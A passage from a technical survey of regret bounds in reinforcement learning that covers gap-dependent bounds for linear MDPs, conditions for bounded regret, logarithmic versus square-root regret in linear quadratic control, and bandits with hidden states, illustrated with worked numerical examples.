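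The proof counts episodes by the size of their error and ignores which state-action pair caused it, so one action with a gap of 0.001 makes the bound as large as if every action had that gap. The minimisation for linked arms would give an exact constant. The regret of optimistic algorithms can exceed that constant by an arbitrarily large factor in linear bandits, and therefore in linear MDPs, since a linear bandit is a linear MDP with one step.

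The minimum gap is taken over all states, including those the learner rarely visits, so requiring it to be positive is a strong condition when states are continuous. If the features change smoothly with the state, so does the difference between the values of two actions. This difference passes through zero where the better action switches, so nearby states have arbitrarily small gaps. The minimum gap is then 0 and the theorem doesn't apply.

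### Narrower bounds, and a factor of d

*Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* improves the upper bound by analysing a better algorithm, LSVI-UCB++, which *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) introduced. This algorithm gives an observation less weight in the regression when the next state's value varies more. Its worst-case regret over K episodes is of order d√(H³K), up to logarithms, which is the best possible.

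The new proof looks at each episode from the first mistake onwards. Let n be the number of episodes with a mistake and X the total overestimate from those mistakes on, which is an upper bound on regret. Each such overestimate is at least the minimum gap, so n × (minimum gap) ≤ X. Up to logarithms, the proof also shows that

X ≤ d√(H³n) + d⁶H⁵

This is the worst-case rate with n in place of K, plus a start-up term. Replacing n by X/(minimum gap) and solving for X gives a regret of order

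d² H³ / (minimum gap) + d⁶ H⁵

up to logarithms, including those in K. For the sizes used above, the leading term falls from 10⁹ to 10⁶, but the start-up term is 10¹¹. With ten features, the total is smaller than the older LSVI-UCB bound only when the minimum gap is below about 0.001. In the paper's simulations, LSVI-UCB++ had lower regret than the other algorithms tested, and its regret appeared to grow logarithmically.

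The same paper proves that for any algorithm, some linear MDP forces an expected regret of at least order

d H³ log K / (minimum gap)

once K is at least (dH³/(minimum gap)²)². He and colleagues had proved only dH/(minimum gap), without the logarithm. The new construction is like the one Chen and colleagues used for tables, where the process waits for a rare choice between two gambles on a large reward, but it has about d/2 decision states. At each of about H/4 steps, the learner must find out separately for every decision state which action is better. That takes on the order of H²(log K)/(minimum gap)² tries, each adding up to the minimum gap to the regret.

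Every action in a decision state has its own feature, so the hard environment is a small tabular MDP, and the lower bound doesn't capture any difficulty from sharing features. The bound is also numerically weak. For d = H = 10 and a gap of 0.1, it applies only from 10¹² episodes, where it guarantees a regret of at least about 69.

The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of d, apart from logarithms. The paper attributes this factor to a particular kind of optimism, in which the algorithm always adds a bonus of the form β/√m to a least-squares estimate, as LSVI-UCB and LSVI-UCB++ do. It proves that for each such algorithm and large enough K, there is a linear MDP on which the expected regret is at least of order d²H³/(minimum gap).

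The size of the bonus suggests why. The confidence bound must hold in all d directions at once, so β is at least of order √d. If every pair has its own feature, a pair's bonus stays above the gap Δ until the learner has tried the pair about d/Δ² times. Testing that pair alone would take on the order of (log K)/Δ² tries, which is far fewer when d is much larger than log K. With 1,000 features and a million episodes, log K is about 14, so the ratio d/log K is about 70. It is not known whether another algorithm can avoid the extra factor.

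### When optimal play supplies all the information

In the running example with two features, optimal play was enough to determine all the unknowns. *Reinforcement Learning in Linear MDPs* (Papini, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2021) gives the general condition, called UniSOFT. At every step, the features of the state-action pairs that optimal play encounters must span the same space as the features of all pairs that any policy can reach. For a finite list of candidates, the constant was 0 when optimal play ruled out every rival, and UniSOFT is the corresponding condition for linear rewards.

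Their example has two steps, two states and two actions, and all the relevant differences are in the features for step 2:

| Pair at step 2 | Mean reward | Features that satisfy the condition | Features that fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, action 1 (optimal) | 1 | (0, 1) | (30/89, 74/89) |
| State 1, action 2 | 7/8 | (1/4, 3/4) | (1/4, 3/4) |
| State 2, action 1 | 1/2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| State 2, action 2 (optimal) | 5/8 | (3/4, 1/4) | (75/356, 185/356) |

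Both feature maps describe the same environment, with true weights (1/2, 1). In the map that satisfies the condition, the optimal features (0, 1) and (3/4, 1/4) point in different directions, so optimal play determines both weights. In the other map, the features of the optimal action in state 2 are 5/8 of those in state 1, so optimal play determines only one linear combination of the weights. The weights (0.65, 0.939) also fit the data from optimal play, but under them action 1 has reward 0.65 in state 2 and is better than action 2.

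We assume that only the rewards at step 2 are unknown and that their noise is Gaussian with variance 1. Both suboptimal actions have a gap of 1/8, so in a table, ruling out each one takes 128 log K tries and adds 16 log K to the regret. The constant for a table is therefore 32. With the features that fail the condition, testing action 1 in state 2 determines the missing weight, so the constant is 16. With the features that satisfy it, the constant is 0.

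Papini and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary. If the rewards are linear with unknown weights and the condition fails, no algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than K for all weights can have bounded expected regret, even if it knows the transitions. With bounded regret, the learner would make only a bounded number of mistakes, so it would eventually stop gathering data in some relevant direction and could never rule out a better policy that depends on that direction.

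When the condition holds, LSVI-UCB provably has bounded regret with probability at least 1 − 3δ. The square-root bound implies that the learner plays optimally in most episodes. The data therefore grow in proportion to the number of episodes k in every relevant direction, and all confidence intervals shrink like 1/√k. Once they are narrow enough relative to the minimum gap, the learner makes no more mistakes.

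The last mistake can come late if optimal play barely covers some direction of the feature space. The bound on the episode in which it occurs grows with the inverse cube of the smallest positive eigenvalue of the average φφᵀ under optimal play. In the two-state example, this eigenvalue is about 0.02 at step 1, and the bound without constants is about a billion episodes. In simulations of 30,000 episodes, averaged over 100 runs, the regret of LSVI-UCB levelled off with the good features, far sooner than the bound guarantees, and kept growing with the others.

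A learner with several valid feature maps doesn't need to know which one is good. Papini and colleagues' LSVI-LEADER algorithm computes an optimistic estimate from each map and uses the lowest. Regret can stay bounded even if no single map satisfies the condition, as long as each reachable state-action pair has some map in which its features lie in the span of the features of optimal actions. With N maps, the gap-dependent regret bound grows by a factor of N.

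### Bounded regret without good features

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes*, dropped the condition on features. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the regret of their algorithm, Cert-LSVI-UCB, is at most of order

d³ H⁵ log(1/δ) / (minimum gap)

for every K, up to logarithms that don't involve K. The algorithm sorts its data into phases, where phase l is responsible for a precision of about 2^(−l), and discards actions that are clearly worse at that precision. Older proofs used one confidence level for the whole run, which brought in log K. Here the confidence level of a phase depends only on l. Phases much finer than the minimum gap have no suboptimal actions left to discard, so later episodes add no regret.

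This doesn't contradict the log K lower bound or the necessity of the span condition, because both concern expected regret. With the features that fail the condition, a learner could stop testing action 1 in state 2 after 128 log(1/δ) tries. With δ = 0.01, its regret from those tests is 74, however many episodes follow. But in an environment where action 1 is better, the learner could dismiss it in up to 1 percent of runs and then lose reward in every later visit. With δ = 1/K, which a bound on expected regret again requires, the tests add 16 log K to its regret, or 221 for a million episodes. Zhang and colleagues make the same substitution in their bound and get d³H⁵ log K/(minimum gap) for expected regret.

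### When the features are only approximately right

Wrong features can mislead a learner permanently, just as a list of models that omits the true one can. In the two-feature version of the running example, the learner predicts from the data on a that b leads from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.4. If the true probability is 0.55, a learner that relies on the features keeps playing a, although b is better. If the true probability were 0.45, the prediction would still be wrong but harmless, because a would be the better action.

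Results for approximately linear environments therefore compare the approximation error with the gap. Let ζ bound both the error in each mean reward and the total variation distance between each next-state distribution and its linear approximation. Jin and colleagues prove that a version of LSVI-UCB has regret of order √(d³H³T) + ζdHT, up to logarithmic factors. The second term is proportional to T, and for d = H = 10 and ζ = 0.01 it equals T, the largest regret possible.

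Zhang and colleagues show that Cert-LSVI-UCB keeps its bounded regret, with the same probability, if ζ is below about

(minimum gap) / (√d H²)

and the algorithm doesn't need to know ζ or the gap. An error of ζ in the transitions shifts the predicted next value by up to about ζH at each step, these shifts add up over H steps, and a least-squares fit can amplify them by about √d. The total has to stay below the minimum gap. For d = H = 10 and a gap of 0.1, the limit is about 0.0003, so the features would have to give every next-state distribution to within 0.03 percentage points.

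The algorithm also guards against bad estimates. If the optimistic estimate from one phase falls below the pessimistic estimate from another, it stops there and uses the previous phase's choice.

Larger errors can make learning infeasible. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Du and others that an error of order √(H/d), under a weaker measure of error than ζ, can force any learner to use on the order of 2^H samples, even if it can query any state-action pair directly.

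## Linear control, where the class decides the growth rate

Most of the logarithmic bounds so far divide by a minimum gap. Linear control has continuous actions and no such gap, but its regret is still logarithmic in some classes of environments and grows like √T in others.

### The linear quadratic regulator

In linear control, the state x and the control u are vectors of real numbers, such as the position and speed of a vehicle and the force of its engine. The next state is

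x′ = A x + B u + w

where A and B are fixed matrices and w is random noise. Each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu, with known matrices Q and R, so large states and large controls are both expensive. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) problem is to minimise the long-run average cost. The optimal control is a fixed matrix times the state, u = −Kx, and K is called the feedback.

Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, uses an example whose first coordinate makes a convenient one-dimensional system. It has a = 0.6, b = 1 and a cost of 0.82x² + u² per step, and we let the noise have variance 1. Starting from x instead of 0 adds px² to the total future cost, where p solves the Bellman equation for this problem, known as the Riccati equation:

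p = q + a²p − (abp)² / (r + b²p)

Here q = 0.82 and r = 1 are the cost weights. The solution is p = 1, because 0.82 + 0.36 − 0.18 = 1. The optimal feedback is k = abp/(r + b²p) = 0.3, so under optimal play the next state is 0.3x + w. The action gap of a control u in state x is

(r + b²p)(u + kx)² = 2(u + 0.3x)²

The loss per step can be arbitrarily small, so there is no minimum gap. But the loss grows roughly with the square of the error in the feedback, so it is very small when the error is small. A learner that uses a feedback of 0.4 instead of 0.3 loses 0.021 per step, and one that uses 0.31 loses only 0.00022.

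*On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) proves that regret is of the same order as the sum of the squared errors in the feedback. Estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√t, so their squares shrink like 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over T steps is about log T. This is a second way to get logarithmic regret, and it doesn't require a gap.

Quadratic costs alone do not guarantee logarithmic regret. Cassel, Cohen and Koren (2020), in *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently*, point out that Shamir proved a square-root lower bound on regret for bandits with quadratic losses in 2013. A quadratic loss is flat near its minimum, so trying actions there gives little information about where the minimum is. In linear control, the noise keeps moving the state, and the learner can see how the system responds. Regret's growth rate depends on whether that response determines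 the optimal feedback.

### When the learner knows one of the two matrices

Suppose the learner knows b but not a. Subtracting bu from the next state leaves ax + w, so every step gives a noisy measurement of a, whatever the control. The state has variance 1.1 under optimal play, so after t steps the estimate of a has variance of about 1/(1.1t). An error of δ in this estimate shifts the computed feedback by about 0.6δ. The loss at step t is therefore about 0.72/t, and total regret is about 0.72 log T, or 10 at a million steps.

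Regret grows logarithmically here because some systems are arbitrarily close to the true one, and the learner never finishes telling them apart from it. In bandits, the logarithm comes from confusing environments. This problem has none, because optimal play identifies a, so a lower bound based on them would be 0.

If the learner knows a but not b, it can subtract ax from the next state and estimate b from what remains, bu + w. The optimal control is u = −0.3x, which is rarely close to zero, so the error in the estimate of b also shrinks like 1/√t. The optimal feedback barely depends on b in this example, and regret is only about 0.02 log T.

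Cassel and colleagues prove an expected regret of order log² T in both cases, with one extra condition when B is the unknown matrix. Their algorithm starts with a known feedback that keeps the state from growing without limit, then works in phases, each four times as long as the last. At the start of each phase, it estimates the unknown matrix by least squares, then plays the optimal feedback for that estimate without added exploration. If the state becomes too large, the algorithm returns permanently to the initial feedback. Without this rule, a rare bad estimate could make the state grow exponentially and dominate the expected regret.

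*Minimal Expected Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (Jedra, 2021) reduced the regret bound from order log² T to log T. With d_x state dimensions and d_u control dimensions, the bound is of order d_x² log T when only A is unknown, which matches a lower bound by Lai. When only B is unknown, it is of order d_x(d_x + d_u) log T, which Jedra conjectures is optimal.

The extra condition is that the optimal controls vary in every direction, so that K Kᵀ is invertible. Cassel and colleagues call such a feedback non-degenerate. In one dimension this means k ≠ 0. The condition always fails when there are more controls than state dimensions. For example, with two engines and a one-dimensional state, optimal play always uses the engines in the same proportion, so the learner can't separate their effects.

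Cassel and colleagues study the case near k = 0 using a system with a = 1/√5, a per-step cost of x² + u², and b equal to either +β or −β for some tiny β. The optimal feedback is also tiny, and its sign depends on the sign of b. The learner can ignore b and play u = 0, which loses about 0.39β² per step, or it can use larger controls to find the sign. One unit of evidence requires squared controls that add up to 1/(2β²), which adds about the same amount to the regret. Over a million steps, both options add about 440 to the regret when β = 0.034. This regret is of order √T, and the hardest β shrinks as T grows, as the hardest gap did for two arms.

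The theorem itself has a much smaller constant. It guarantees regret of at least √T/3100 − 4 for noise of variance 1, which is positive only after about 154 million steps. The logarithmic guarantee still applies for any fixed nonzero b, but its constant grows without limit as b approaches 0. The square root therefore appears only if the class includes systems arbitrarily close to the degenerate one.

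### When both matrices are unknown

When a and b are both unknown, the hard systems are no longer confined to special cases. Under u = −0.3x, which is optimal for a = 0.6, b = 1, the next state is (a − 0.3b)x + w. Raising b by Δ and a by 0.3Δ leaves this unchanged, so playing this control can't distinguish that system from a = 0.63, b = 1.1. The optimal feedback coefficient is 0.300 for the first system and 0.314 for the second. For small Δ, the coefficient changes by about 0.15Δ.

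The learner can detect the change only by departing from u = −0.3x. A departure of size v adds 2v² to the regret and yields Δ²v²/2 units of evidence, so collecting log T units adds 4 log T/Δ² to the regret, however the learner spreads the departures. That is 400 log T for Δ = 0.1 and 40,000 log T for Δ = 0.01. Since Δ can be arbitrarily small, the regret constant is infinite, and a consistent algorithm's regret must grow faster than log T.

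A learner doesn't need to resolve tiny values of Δ, however, because an error of Δ adds only about 0.049Δ² per step. It can add random noise to its controls and reduce that noise over time. Suppose the noise has variance c/√t at step t. By step T:

- the noise itself has added 4c√T to the regret
- the remaining errors in the invisible direction have added about 0.049√T/c

Halving c halves the first amount and doubles the second. The total is smallest at c = 0.11, where it is about 0.89√T. At a million steps this is 890, compared with 10 when the learner knows b. By then the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.011, compared with 0.31 for the control itself.

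Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate. For every sufficiently non-degenerate system and every algorithm, the regret is at least of order √(d_u² d_x T) on that system or on another one at a distance of order T^(−1/4). They match this bound up to logarithms with an algorithm that plays the optimal feedback for its current estimate plus random noise, and updates the estimate in phases that double in length. Such undirected exploration can be exponentially bad in tabular MDPs. It works in LQR because the learner can try every control direction, and learn from it at once, without first travelling to a distant state.

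*Logarithmic Regret in Adaptive Control of Noisy Linear Quadratic Regulator Systems* (Akbari, Gharesifard and Linder, 2022) shows that a controller can still achieve polylogarithmic regret with both matrices unknown if it periodically receives a hint.

### Hidden changes that matter

An invisible change is harmful only if it changes the optimal feedback, and Liu uses this to determine which of the two rates applies. A system satisfies controller identifiability if every change that is invisible under its optimal feedback leaves the optimal feedback the same to first order. Liu lets A and B depend on shared unknown parameters and considers the worst case over systems within a distance of order T^(−1/4) of a known one. If the known system satisfies the condition, the worst-case regret is of order log T, or bounded if no parameter affects the optimal feedback to first order. If it doesn't, the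 regret is of order √T.

Applied to the one-dimensional example with different unknowns and centres, the result is:

| Known centre | Unknown | Invisible change | Effect on the feedback | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.6, b = 1 | a | none | | log T |
| a = 0.6, b = 1 | b | none | | log T |
| a = 0.6, b = 1 | a and b | a by 0.3Δ, b by Δ | changes | √T |
| a = 0.6, b = 0 | b | b | changes | √T |
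| a = 0, b = 1 | a and b | b | none | log T |
| a = 0, b = 1 | b | b | none | bounded |

In the last two rows, the state has no memory at the centre, so the best control is 0 whatever b is. The learner therefore loses nothing by not knowing b.

The same reasoning applies to an older case. Matni and colleagues trace logarithmic regret in control back to work by Lai and Robbins on keeping the variance of the state small when control is free (r = 0). The optimal feedback gain is then a/b, which cancels the current state's effect on the next one. Invisible changes scale a and b by the same factor, so a/b stays the same.

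*Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025) extends the favourable case to nonlinear systems. Its algorithm has polylogarithmic regret if data from the optimal policy are enough to identify the unknown parameters.

### Other growth rates

When the learner sees only noisy measurements of the state, regret can grow at a rate other than log T or √T. Liu (2026), in *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets*, classifies the worst-case regret for fixed, compact classes of such systems. The regret for each class is bounded, logarithmic, proportional to T, or of order T^α for some fraction α between 0 and 1.

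The exponent of T in the regret depends on how quickly the evidence distinguishing two systems shrinks as their optimal controllers become more alike. Let s be the squared difference between the controllers. Using the wrong one loses about s per step. If each step gives evidence of order s^ρ, the learner can't tell the systems apart until T is about s^(−ρ), and by then it has lost about Ts = T^(1−1/ρ). In the LQR example with a and b unknown, a learner that deviates from one optimal controller by the difference between the two gets evidence of order s² per step, so ρ = 2 and regret is of order √T. Liu also constructs a class with ρ = 3/2, where regret is of order T^(1/3).

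Regret grows linearly when the learner never receives the relevant data. In Liu's example, the state has two components, z and h, and the learner sees only a noisy measurement y of z. The next value of h is θz + u plus noise, where θ is unknown and u is the control. h affects the cost, but the learner sees neither. The best control is −θy/4, but neither θ nor the control affects the measurements, so no experiment can reveal θ. If θ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, even a learner that assumes θ = 0 may lose 0.25 per step, or 250,000 over a million steps. Liu proves that if the cost depends only on the measurements and the controls, with fixed positive weights, regret is never worse than order √T.

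### Bandits with hidden states

The regret constant can also be infinite with finitely many actions and a clear gap, as with the bandits with hidden internal states in *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (June 2026). The learner sees only the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and doesn't know how many states each arm has. Regret compares the learner with the best single arm.

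Suppose two such arms have long-run averages of 0.6 and 0.5. In a rival environment, the worse arm behaves as before, except that each pull has a small probability ε of moving it to a state that gives reward 1 forever, which makes it the better arm in the long run. Until the jump, its rewards look the same as in the true environment, and the probability of n pulls without a jump is about e^(−εn). Ruling out the rival therefore takes (log T)/ε pulls. Over a million steps, this is about 1,400 pulls for ε = 0.01 and 14,000 for ε = 0.001. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, the number of pulls must grow faster than any multiple of log T.

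In LQR, the harder two systems are to tell apart, the less regret comes from confusing them. In this bandit class, the rival arm stays 0.4 better than the other arm in the long run, however small ε is, so the worst case is worse than in LQR. For every algorithm and every T, some bandit in the class has regret of at least 11T/4800, which is about 2,300 at a million steps.

The paper proves that regret grows faster than log T for consistent algorithms that switch arms rarely, if the best arm is unique and its average reward is below 1. Switching is rare if the number of switches to an arm grows more slowly than the number of its pulls. The proof uses this condition to convert pulls of a bad arm into regret. Without this condition, a learner might benefit from switching, for example if an arm recovers while idle.

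The paper conjectures that the condition is unnecessary for self-degrading bandits, in which idle arms tend, given what the learner has observed, to move to worse states. It proves that no algorithm can beat the best single arm by more than a constant in those bandits. The faster-than-logarithmic lower bound for algorithms that switch often remains unproved.

Their algorithm, UCB-NOM, is optimistic and keeps playing an arm until its number of pulls has doubled. Its regret is of order f(T)² log T for any function f that grows without limit. A slower-growing f gives a better rate, but the guarantee holds only once f exceeds a threshold that depends on the bias spans of the arms. If the threshold is 5, f = log t reaches it after about 148 steps, while f = log log t needs about 10^64.

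If the learner knows an upper limit on the bias spans and on the average wait before it may switch, f can be constant and regret is logarithmic again. The limit on the spans excludes the hardest rivals. An arm with an average reward of 0.5 that jumps with probability ε takes 1/ε pulls on average to jump, at a loss of 0.5 per pull, so its bias span is about 0.5/ε. A learner that knows the span is at most 50 can therefore ignore any rival of this kind with ε below 0.01.
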